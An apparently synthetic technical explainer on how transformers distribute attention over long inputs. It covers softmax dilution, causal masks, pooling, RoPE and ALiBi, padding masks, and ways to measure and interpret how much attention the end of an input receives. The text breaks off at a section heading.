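# Positional attention decay in long transformer inputs: when later tokens lose weight, why, and what padding does to them

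## How a transformer distributes attention over a sequence

Positional attention decay loosely refers to a reported pattern in which a transformer gives less weight to text that appears later in the input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and this kind of neural network now underlies nearly all language models and many classifiers and search systems. In attention, its central operation, each token distributes a total weight of exactly 1 over the tokens it draws on, however many there are. In some designs, tokens near the end of a long input receive little of this weight, while in others they receive a fairly large share.

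### From tokens to weights

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and its position is its place in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original transformer) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each update every vector. Most of the arithmetic in a layer handles each position separately. Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another, so the end of a document can affect an output computed at another position only through attention.

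For each token, the attention step multiplies the vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as the information a position seeks, the key as what a position offers, and the value as the content that actually moves. The score between token *i* and token *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, divided by a constant:

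$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the vectors' components behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, and that large scores would leave the softmax that follows with almost no gradient for training to use. With $d_k = 64$, a typical product is about 8 in magnitude, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings it back to about 1.

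The next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Take the four tokens "The dam burst overnight" and look from "burst". Suppose its scores are 0, 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight | Weight with "overnight" masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| dam | 2 | 7.389 | 0.610 | 0.665 |
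| burst | 1 | 2.718 | 0.225 | 0.245 |
| overnight | 0 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Sum | | 12.107 | 1 | 1 |

The attention output at "burst" is then 0.083 times the value vector of "The", plus 0.610 times that of "dam", and so on. (The last column matters further down.)

A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, so modest differences in score produce very uneven weights. A token's weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Adding a fifth token with a score of 1 raises the sum to 14.825, which cuts the weight on "dam" from 0.610 to 0.498 even though the score of "dam" hasn't changed. This effect, called dilution, happens in every transformer with a softmax. No visible token gets a weight of exactly zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive, so ten thousand irrelevant tokens with low scores still take some of the total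 weight.

### Heads, layers and the residual connection

A layer does all this several times in parallel, once in each of its heads. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The layer joins the heads' outputs and mixes them with one more matrix. The original transformer had eight heads per layer and six layers in each of its two stacks. The smaller version of the text encoder BERT (Devlin et al., 2018) has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every token in it has 144 separate weight distributions. A claim that "the model attends little to the end" is therefore based on an average over these distributions or a selection of them.

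Attention weights are also harder to interpret after the first layer. By then, the vector at "burst" already contains a lot of information from "dam". When "overnight" attends to "burst" in the second layer, it also picks up that information, without giving "dam" any weight directly. Tokens near the end of an input can get information from distant positions in the same way. A weight on a position in layer 10 therefore applies to whatever information has collected there, which may have little to do with the original word.

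The residual connection adds the attention output to each token's incoming vector, so the result is $x + \text{Attention}(x)$, with a rescaling step called layer normalisation. In the worked example, "burst" has a weight of only 0.225 on itself, but its old vector is still carried forward in full. An attention weight is therefore a share of the addition and does not measure how large the addition is relative to the existing vector. If no token attends to a token in the tail in one layer, that token's vector remains at its own position, and a later layer can still retrieve it.

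### Encoders and language models

In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other token on either side. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by selecting 15% of the tokens, hiding most of those, and having the model predict the originals from the context on both sides.

A language model learns to predict the next token, and training scores its predictions at every position in the text at once. If a token could attend to later tokens, the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. A causal mask prevents this by letting each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting each forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, the forbidden token gets a weight of exactly zero and the other weights increase proportionally, as in the last column of the table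 above. The mask accounts for most of the architectural difference between the two families. Devlin and colleagues built the smaller BERT to match OpenAI's first GPT in size and call the two nearly identical apart from the masking.

The mask makes positions unequal even before training. In a 4,096-token input to a language model, all 4,096 positions can attend to the first token, 97 can attend to token 4,000, and only the last position can attend to the last token. But later positions have more context. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) note in *Train Short, Test Long* that a training sequence of length *L* gives *L* predictions with an average of (*L* + 1)/2 tokens of context. In this example, context grows from one token at the first position to 4,096 at the last, and averages about 2,048.

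An encoder has no such built-in slope if every layer lets all tokens attend to each other, but some long-input encoders leave out connections to save computation. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) presents ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens but lets all tokens attend to each other only in every third layer. In the other layers, each token attends within a sliding window of 128 tokens, so a token at the front of a long document cannot attend directly to the end.

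### The reading position and pooling

A transformer produces one final vector per token, but a classifier or a search index needs one vector per text. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one, either by selecting one or by combining several. If a single token's vector is used, that token is called the reading position.

BERT puts a special token, [CLS], in front of every input and uses its final vector to represent the whole text, though Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary without further training on a task. Language models generate text by predicting from the last token. Developers who turn them into embedding models, which map a text to a single vector for search or comparison, usually use the last token too. For example, *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends an end-of-sequence token and takes its final vector. *Compass-Embedding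 v4* (2026), on a multilingual model for e-commerce, explains that under a causal mask each token can attend only to its predecessors, so only the last position has access to the whole input.

*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares classifying from the last token of a causal model with classifying from the first, using the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and two datasets. Last-token pooling reached a micro-F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.853 on a task with five classes and 0.866 on one with fourteen. A trainable [CLS] token at the front reached 0.301 and 0.000. Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector is the same for every document and can't help tell them apart.

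Mean pooling averages the final vectors of all tokens instead of reading from a single position. In that Llama experiment it performed about as well as last-token pooling, scoring slightly higher on the five-class task (0.864) and slightly lower on the other (0.851). *M3DR* (2025) found a much larger difference in a model for retrieving document pages, built on the causal language model Gemma 3. Last-token pooling scored 49.3 and mean pooling 35.9 on NDCG@5, which rates the ranking of the first five results out of 100. The tasks are very different, and neither result shows which method will work better in a new causal model.

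*EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues at Google, 2025) also started from Gemma 3 but converted it into an encoder, with attention in both directions. Mean pooling did slightly better than the alternatives, scoring 53.6 averaged over types of task, against 52.6 to 53.1 for first-token pooling, last-token pooling and a trained attention pooler. The choice of where to read the embedding from seems to matter less once every token can attend to every other.

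Mean pooling weights every output vector equally, which treats the last tokens of a sequence roughly fairly in an encoder but not in a causal model. In a 4,096-token input to a causal model, information from the first token can enter every vector in the average, while information from the last token enters only one.

### Position encodings

The score formula does not include position. Without a position signal, shuffling the input makes attention return the same vectors in shuffled order, as Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers*. A causal mask provides some information about order, an exception that *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes, but nearly all models also use a position encoding, which explicitly gives the model each token's position.

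BERT uses learned absolute position vectors. It keeps a table with one trained vector per position and adds the matching vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Press and colleagues note that such a model cannot represent a position beyond its training length, which is usually 512 tokens for encoders of BERT's generation. Software commonly cuts longer inputs at that point, so the tokens after it receive no attention.

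*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, two coordinates at a time, with a different speed for each pair. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on position only through the difference between their angles, so RoPE treats tokens 10 and 15 exactly as it treats tokens 1,010 and 1,015. The rotation happens in every layer and leaves the values unchanged. Li cautions against treating the common claim that RoPE makes attention fade with distance as a rule, since each coordinate pair's contribution rises and falls periodically as the distance grows. RoPE is also the encoding a reader is most likely to meet. According to Li's survey of published designs up to August 2026, the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families all use it, though Kimi K3 has no explicit position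 encoding. ModernBERT uses RoPE too, so it is not limited to language models.

ALiBi, from Press and colleagues, adds nothing to the vectors and subtracts a penalty from each score:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j - m\,|i - j|$$

ALiBi fixes the slope *m* for each head, and with eight heads the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. For a token 100 positions away, the steepest head subtracts 50 from the attention score, leaving practically nothing after the exponential. The gentlest subtracts 0.39, leaving about 68% of the unpenalised value. ALiBi's decay is deliberate, and it grows with distance from the attending token. In a language model that reads from its last token, it therefore penalises the beginning of the input far more than the end.

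### Padding and the attention mask

Hardware processes a batch of sequences as a rectangular block, so they need equal length. The usual solution is to add padding tokens, which carry no meaning, to the shorter ones. Hugging Face's *Glossary* defines the attention mask as the argument that indicates which tokens the model should attend to and which it should not. Like the causal mask, it gives excluded tokens a score of minus infinity and hence a weight of zero. Mean pooling must also apply the mask, or the average will include the padding vectors. Some models remove the padding instead. To avoid wasted computation, Warner and colleagues designed ModernBERT to do this, joining the sequences in a batch end to end and using the mask to keep them separate.

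Filler text differs from padding, although people sometimes call it that. The task doesn't need it, but the mask does not hide it, so it competes with the other visible tokens in the softmax.

### The tail, seen from the reading position

Suppose an input has 4,096 tokens and its tail is the last 512. If a token spread its attention evenly, 12.5% would go to the tail. An encoder that reads from [CLS] does so at the start of the input, more than 3,500 tokens before the tail begins. A language model reads from a position inside the tail, so any preference for nearby tokens increases the tail's share of attention.

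Depth may counteract the preference for nearby tokens. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that with a causal mask and no position encoding, every token's context converges on the first token as layers are added. This happens because early tokens contribute both directly and through every later token that has attended to them. Distance-based encodings such as ALiBi and RoPE favour nearby tokens within each layer, so the two effects compete. The proof covers a simplified network with a single head and no residual connection, and it shows the direction of the effect more than its size.

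The end of a long input may get less than its share of attention from the position where the model's output is read. Whether it does, and why, depends on the model family. For the same text, the answer can differ between an encoder that reads from [CLS] and a language model that reads from its last token.

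## Measuring how much attention the end of an input receives

Checking whether a model neglects the end of its input takes little arithmetic. Most mistakes come from reading the attention weights from the wrong token or averaging them too soon.

In the 4,096-token input from before, the 512-token tail would receive 12.5% of the attention under an even split. Suppose the answer depends only on a 20-token sentence in that tail. An even split would give that sentence 20/4,096 of the attention, or about 0.5%.

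### The procedure

The first step is to choose the reading position, which is [CLS] or the last token, depending on the model. The last token of a prompt often belongs to the chat template, which follows the user's text. *Integral Transformer* (2025) measures attention from the last token. *QRAE* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing which search results an AI agent should keep, reads the final token's weights after the model has processed the whole input and before it generates anything. Once generation starts, each new token becomes the reading position. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures attention at every generation step, on a task where the model has to look up a different line of the input each time. A mean-pooled encoder reads from all positions, so its attention should be averaged over all attending tokens.

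The next step is to fix the length of the tail in tokens before looking at any weights, because choosing it afterwards makes it easy to find some stretch that appears to receive little attention.

The next step is to extract the weights, which Fu (2024) describes as a three-dimensional array indexed by layer, head and position in the context. Fast attention code often doesn't return them. When it didn't, *Counting on Thinking* (2026) passed the same text through the model again with a slower, explicit form of attention that does. Only the reading position's row of weights is needed, which saves a lot of memory. For a 4,096-token input and a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the full matrices hold about 2.4 billion weights and the single rows about 590,000.

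For each layer $\ell$ and head $h$, add up the weights that the reading position $r$ gives to the last $m$ tokens:

$$T^{(\ell,h)} = \sum_{j=N-m+1}^{N} a^{(\ell,h)}_{rj}$$

Here $N$ is the number of real tokens in the input and $T$ is the tail attention mass. This definition of $T$ is a working one, because the literature seems to have no standard definition. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) uses a similar measure, "fixed-window mass", which is the share of attention that falls on the most recent $L$ tokens. The two agree when the reading position is the last token, but not when it is [CLS].

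Now divide by the even share:

$$R^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{T^{(\ell,h)}}{m/N}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the tail's share of attention equals its share of the tokens. If [CLS] gives the tail 5% in the running example, the ratio is 0.4. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) uses the same baseline, assuming that without strong preferences a passage's expected attention equals its share of the tokens. This baseline is a reference point, not a target, because a model that works well should give the deciding sentence far more than 0.5%.

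Dividing by an even share matters because the raw share and the ratio can move in opposite directions. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained small language models on 96-token sequences and tested them on sequences of up to 768. In their plain softmax model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, while its ratio to an even share rose from about 30 to about 97.

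Repeating the measurement at several input lengths, with the same tail text and changes only to the text before it, shows whether a fall in tail mass is only dilution. With a 512-token tail, the even share is 50% at 1,024 tokens, 25% at 2,048, 12.5% at 4,096 and 6.25% at 8,192. If the tail mass matches these values, its ratio to the even share stays at 1 and the whole fall is dilution. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* shows that if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no softmax weight in a row of $t$ tokens can exceed $e^{2B}/t$, so a window of fixed length must eventually lose its share as $t$ grows. This bound is loose, and with $B = 5$ it constrains nothing until the input is far longer than 22,000 tokens.

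One input isn't enough for a reliable measurement, because attention depends on content. Tan and colleagues average over 100 inputs, and *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) averages over 256 sequences. Published figures for a similar model are a poor substitute for measuring the model itself. Rizwan and colleagues trained the same architecture three times on the same data and found that the first token's average share of attention was 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405.

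### Entropy and the effective number of tokens

Tail mass covers one region. Attention entropy describes how widely the whole row of weights is spread:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{rj}\ln a_{rj}, \qquad H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\ln N}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

The entropy $H$ of the attention weights is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln N$ when all $N$ tokens have equal weight. For 4,096 tokens, the maximum is 8.32 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). This maximum rises with $N$, so raw entropy tends to grow with input length. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, remove this effect by dividing $H$ by $\ln N$, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

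The effective number of tokens, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is probably the easiest of these to interpret. It is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give the same entropy. *AdaRoPE* (2026) defines an "effective sequence length" in the same way, but uses a family of entropies with an adjustable order. The ordinary entropy above is the limit as the order approaches 1. At order 2, the effective length is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the largest weights more influence.

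The table shows five ways in which the reading position could distribute its attention in the running example.

| Attention pattern | Tail mass | Ratio to even share | Entropy (nats) | Entropy / ln N | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all 4,096 tokens | 12.5% | 1.0 | 8.32 | 1.00 | 4,096 |
| Even over the first 64 | 0% | 0 | 4.16 | 0.50 | 64 |
| Even over the last 64 | 100% | 8.0 | 4.16 | 0.50 | 64 |
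| Half on the first token, the rest even | 6.25% | 0.5 | 4.85 | 0.58 | 128 |
| Tail tokens at a little under half the weight of the others | 6.25% | 0.5 | 8.30 | 1.00 | 4,009 |

Entropy doesn't depend on where in the input the attention falls, so it can't detect positional decay by itself. Attention spread evenly over the first 64 tokens has the same entropy as attention spread evenly over the last 64.

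Tail mass can also mislead. In the last two rows it has fallen to half the even share, for entirely different reasons. In the fifth row, the model really does give tail tokens less weight than the others, and the entropy barely changes. In the fourth row there is no positional decay: every token after the first has the same weight, but the first token has taken half the budget. Tail mass halves and entropy drops from 8.32 to 4.85 nats. (The order-2 effective length would be about 4 here, against 128 in the table, so it is important to state which version a figure uses.)

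The fourth row is a realistic case. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* measured how much attention token 4,096 gave to token 1 in inputs of 4,096 tokens. In every layer except the bottom two, the first token often received more than half of the total. Such a token is called an attention sink, and the section on language models covers why sinks form. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that, in a 4,096-token sample from a multi-turn agent task, only 13.5% of the attention from the response went to the content of the context after standard fine-tuning.

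The remedy is to report the first token's weight $a_{r1}$ separately and compute the tail's share of what remains:

$$R' = \frac{T/(1-a_{r1})}{m/(N-1)}$$

This brings the ratio back to 1.0 in the fourth row but leaves it at 0.5 in the fifth. When the reading position is [CLS], $a_{r1}$ is the token's weight on itself, and the same correction applies.

Neither tail mass nor entropy shows whether the deciding sentence receives any attention. A model could give the tail 30% of its attention and put all of that share on the question and the closing punctuation. Summing the weights over the sentence's 20 tokens and comparing the total with 0.5% fills this gap. Some evidence suggests that this total is the measure most closely related to errors. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that, over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of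 the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained only 2% to 8%. In contexts without conflicting material, losses were small and attention explained only 2% to 10%.

### How the measurement goes wrong

Averaging attention over heads can hide a loss of attention to the end of the input. Ye and colleagues describe a small set of "retrieval heads", about 1% to 2% of all heads, that fetch relevant text from far back in the input. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) analysed two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and found few such heads, nearly all in the later half of the layers and largely the same ones from document to document. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, of which 15 retrieve from the end of the input and give it 60% of their attention, while the others give it 10%. The average is 10.75%. If the 15 stopped retrieving and fell to 10%, the average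 would fall only to 10%, which is easy to miss. Plotting the heads individually, or at least listing the ten highest, would show the drop.

Retrieval heads also show why it helps to measure the rank of a line by attention as well as its share. Ye and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of connections in a graph and had it trace a path. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step dropped from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps the retrieval heads still ranked the correct line among the top 5% of lines by attention, but the share of attention they gave it fell steeply. Share alone would have suggested that the heads had lost track of the line, when their rankings showed that they were still working.

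The order of averaging also matters for entropy. If 12 heads each put all their weight on a different token, each head has an entropy of 0. Averaging their weights first gives an entropy of ln 12 = 2.48 nats, equivalent to equal weight on 12 tokens, although no head spreads its weight that way. Li and colleagues average over heads first and use one middle layer, whereas *Counting on Thinking* computes entropy for each head before averaging, so their figures aren't comparable. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) reports that entropy differs between heads and, in some heads, also shifts a lot from one query token to the next. Tail mass is a sum of weights, so averaging it over heads gives the same result in either order, but the average still hides the differences between heads.

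Averaging over layers raises similar difficulties. Fu found that in a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context, attention in the first two layers was mostly uniform, and that these layers and the last one looked quite different from those in between. In Rizwan and colleagues' plain model, the average layer gave the first token 31.6% of its attention and the worst layer gave it 63.3%. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares the share of attention that groups of tokens receive with their share of the input in a 28-layer model. One group made up 38.5% of the tokens and received 3.0% of the attention in the first layer and 32.6% in the last. Anyone who looked only at the first layer would conclude that the model almost ignored this group. In the sliding-window layers of an encoder such as ModernBERT, the tail mass measured from [CLS] is always zero, so those layers need to be reported separately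 from the global ones.

Counting padding as part of the input distorts these measures. If the software pads the 4,096-token input on the right to 8,192, the last 512 slots contain only padding, which the mask excludes, so the tail mass is exactly zero. In a full-attention layer, an exact zero almost always points to a mask, because softmax gives every visible token some weight. A subtler mistake is to find the tail correctly but leave $N$ at 8,192. The even share then comes out at 6.25% instead of 12.5%, and a model that gives the tail exactly its share appears to give it twice that. Normalised entropy comes out too low, with perfectly even attention scoring 0.92 instead of 1.

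*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) handles padding properly in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The output token comes right after the caption, and the mask gives the padding after it a weight of zero. The paper also plots the average attention score before the softmax from the output token to each text token, for two versions of CLIP adapted to long captions. These scores fall steadily beyond about 50 tokens. Unlike attention weights, they don't have to sum to 1, so dilution can't explain the fall. Scores before the softmax are therefore a useful second measurement wherever the software exposes them.

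In a language model, only tokens in the tail can attend to the tail, so in an average over all 4,096 attending tokens, the 3,584 before the tail contribute zero. A model that spread its attention evenly at every position would then show a tail mass of about 0.8%, against 12.5% measured from the last token. Averaging this way is an easy mistake to make because it works well enough for the first token, which every token can attend to. It makes the tail mass look tiny for every input and every head. In an encoder that reads from [CLS], the usual error is to use the last token's row out of habit. That row shows what the last token attends to, which may have little effect on the output.

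Cutting one long document at 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens changes the tail along with the length. The last 512 tokens are different text each time, so a fall in tail mass may only mean that the later passage was less relevant. Keeping the deciding sentence, the question and the rest of the tail fixed avoids this problem. Running one length with several different tails helps check whether the tail's content is driving the result. If the ratio varies as much between tails as between lengths, the comparison across lengths isn't informative yet.

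Papers also define attention entropy differently. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, average the weights over heads and then apply a second softmax before computing entropy. The inputs to that second softmax all lie between 0 and 1, so its output is nearly uniform. For the fourth row of the table, their formula gives 8.32 nats instead of 4.85, which no longer reveals the sink.

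### High entropy and worse performance

Several researchers have treated high attention entropy as a sign of trouble. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this most directly, using parallel context encoding. This technique splits a long context into $P$ pieces and encodes each one separately, with its own position numbering. Tokens in one piece can't attend to tokens in another, but the final query tokens can attend to everything. Splitting cuts the computation for the context to roughly $1/P$, but standard models aren't trained on such inputs.

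They ran Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, on four kinds of task at total lengths of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The table below gives the results at 8,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns are percentages.

| Pieces | Predicting text (perplexity) | Learning from examples in the prompt | Questions over retrieved documents | Finding planted facts |
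|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.35 | 66.00 | 60.25 | 99.50 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 63.60 | 59.50 | 94.81 |
| 8 | 6.92 | 44.40 | 48.75 | 41.00 |
| 64 | 10.46 | 10.80 | 33.00 | 0.00 |

The entropy of the query tokens' attention, averaged over all layers and heads, was much higher when the context was split into separately encoded pieces. On the text-prediction task, its correlation with perplexity was about 0.95. Zhang and colleagues attributed the higher entropy to smaller key vectors in these pieces, which lower the attention scores and so flatten the softmax. Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B showed similar trends.

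A correlation like this could arise because splitting harms the model and also raises entropy. So Zhang and colleagues lowered the entropy in two ways. First, they put a shared prefix, a short instruction that every piece can attend to, in front of all the pieces. The prefix's content hardly mattered, and even line breaks worked. The second method, selective attention, scores each piece by the sum of its five highest weights, keeps the two highest-scoring pieces by default and masks the rest. Both methods reduced entropy and improved performance, especially when there were many pieces. Entropy stayed above its normal level with the shared prefix, while selection sometimes took it below. Selection helped more with retrieved documents and planted facts, and the prefix helped more with learning from examples.

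This shows that much of the damage from splitting can be reversed without retraining, and that two quite different changes that lower entropy also recover performance. It doesn't show that lower entropy causes the recovery, because both changes have other effects. Selection removes irrelevant text, which would help whatever the entropy was. Zhang and colleagues note that selection in its most aggressive form, where all layers and heads vote on the same pieces, is the same as a retrieval step. The prefix replaces many sinks with one. If half the attention goes to sinks, dividing that half among 64 sinks instead of one raises entropy by 0.5 × ln 64, or about 2.1 nats, even if the attention to the content stays the same.

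Performance also fell well short of normal after the fixes. With 64 pieces and 8,000 tokens, the best selection settings reached 36.2% on learning from examples, 49.5% on retrieved documents and 24.9% on planted facts, against 66%, 60.25% and 99.5% for the unsplit model. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the key vectors with those from normal encoding and left the value vectors as they were. Queries and keys determine the weights, so this should repair much of the attention pattern, yet it consistently beat the simpler fixes only on text prediction. This suggests that some of the remaining gap comes from changes in the content that attention moves.

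Yang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *APE*, studied the same problem and came closer to changing entropy alone. They lowered the attention temperature, which multiplies all the context scores by a constant above 1 and so sharpens the distribution. Averaged over three tasks and four models, a shared prefix added 5.19 percentage points, lowering the temperature as well added 0.59, and also correcting the total attention on the context added 2.07. The prefix came first, so it may have left less damage for the lower temperature to repair. Still, if flat attention were the main cause of the damage, sharpening it should have helped more.

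Zhang and colleagues interpret high entropy as a sign of uncertainty and confusion, which seems too strong as a general rule. Li and colleagues compared attention entropy with the model's uncertainty about its next token over 97,995 tokens and found a correlation of only −0.19. In some settings, widely spread attention is desirable. Tan and colleagues found that a relevant passage tends to draw attention to several of its tokens (a name, a date, a relation), whereas an accidental match produces a single spike. Their method therefore ranks passages with higher entropy as more relevant, measuring entropy within each passage after subtracting the attention pattern the model produces without the query. Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT to detect hate speech with a penalty on low entropy, and on English data a score for distinguishing hateful from harmless sentences that mention women rose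 from 70.97 to 80.08.

Attention can have normal entropy and still be concentrated on the wrong text. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) tested several sparse attention designs, which attend to selected blocks of text instead of all of it. In one called NSA, entropy stayed fairly stable as inputs grew, but by 64,000 tokens at most 10% of the needed passages overlapped the top-ranked block in any layer.

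## Checking whether low attention means low influence

Even if the reading position gives the tail only 0.4 of its even share, the output may still depend heavily on the tail. Each weight multiplies a value vector, and some value vectors are much longer than others. Later layers and the residual connection also carry information that a single weight doesn't show.

Here is a made-up head with three tokens in view:

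| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Token in the middle | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Token in the tail | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.60 |

The tail token has a sixth of the first token's weight but contributes twice as much. Something similar happens in real models. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) plots attention weights against the lengths of value vectors in GPT-2 and finds that tokens with low weights can have much longer vectors.

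Influence means how much the output changes when an input token changes. Four checks come progressively closer to measuring this, and each takes more work than the one before.

### Weight times value norm

The cheapest correction needs one forward pass and the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of what each token actually adds to a head's output:

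$$c_{rj} = \lVert a_{rj}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is token *j*'s value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, which is what the token would add if it had all the attention weight. The corrected tail share is the sum of $c_{rj}$ over the tail divided by the sum over all tokens.

They ran the smaller BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences of up to 128 tokens. In an average head, the length of $f(x)$ had a standard deviation of 22% of its mean, and in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the tokens that collect the most attention, higher weights tended to be offset by shorter $f(x)$. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], the separator token, and −0.34 for [CLS], against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Because BERT's input ends with a [SEP], raw weights can make the tail look well attended when much of that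 attention goes to a separator that contributes almost nothing.

The same method showed that BERT gives frequent words short vectors. If other models do this too, it might help explain the results of an experiment by Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which raised the weight on those tokens by 16% to 24%. The output of GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 didn't improve, the 3-billion version seemed to get worse, and OPT-1.3B had gains and losses that roughly cancelled. The rate at which attention fell with distance also didn't predict which models retrieved facts well. Some of this evidence is weak. The Llama runs used two random seeds, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the extra attention only at a distance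 of 5 tokens, while the null results were at 40 to 90.

Raising attention to text that contains a possible answer can change the model's answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put three contradictory passwords in a prompt and raised the attention scores of the second. Its probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model switched its answer to that password. They also took 50 maths problems that a model had misread and raised the scores of the overlooked words by hand, after which the model answered 45 correctly. I don't think these results contradict Dangal and Shakya's, because a tail mass figure adds together weight on commas and weight on passwords, which can affect the answer differently.

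Summing value norms can overstate the tokens' combined influence, because two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them. The measure also covers one layer at a time, so it misses information that reached the reading position through an intermediate token.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed the indirect routes. They average each layer's attention over heads, mix in the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiply the layers together:

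$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

The row for the reading position then gives each input token's share. Suppose [CLS] never attends to a tail token *z* in either of two layers. In the upper layer, [CLS] gives a middle token a weight of 0.4, and in the lower layer that middle token gives *z* a weight of 0.5. Rollout halves both weights to account for the residual connection and assigns *z* a share of 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, although [CLS]'s direct weights on *z* are zero. In an encoder such as ModernBERT, where most layers use a narrow attention window, much of the tail's influence reaches [CLS] through such indirect routes.

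Rollout needs no second pass through the model, but it does need the full attention matrices because it traces attention through every intermediate token. Starting with the reading position's row and multiplying it down through the layers takes less computation than multiplying whole matrices.

Abnar and Zuidema used a small six-layer encoder, trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, to test whether low attention means low influence. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the predicted probability. Raw [CLS] attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with those changes, and rollout reached 0.71. But on a DistilBERT model trained for sentiment, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were weak for both raw attention (0.09) and rollout (0.13).

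Rollout does worse in language models. Abnar and Zuidema warned that it would favour the first tokens under a causal mask, and Jin, Dong and Li (2026) show why in *RIFT*. Rollout adds up every route from a token to the output. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes from the token just before the reading position and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back, so many weak routes outweigh a few strong ones. They tested three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model on prompts of roughly 130 to 300 tokens and on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Rollout's correlation with closeness to the answer ranged from −0.91 to −0.54, so its scores mostly reflected how early a token was. Attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as pipe capacities, ranked the Qwen3 tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

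Their alternative scores a token by its single best route. Each step adds a penalty of one divided by its weight (after mixing in the residual), so a single step with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 and makes the whole route score badly. These scores correlated at 0.52 to 0.68 with the effect of replacing tokens, and did better than rollout, attention flow and plain distance in every planned comparison. In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route from the token holding the answer reached the reading position in one step. That fits the retrieval heads described earlier, and it suggests that on lookup tasks a token's largest weight in any layer is more informative than its average over all layers.

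The half-and-half mix is also an assumption. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a share measured in each layer and matches the influence of tokens in decoders much more closely. The section on language models covers this result.

### Gradient influence

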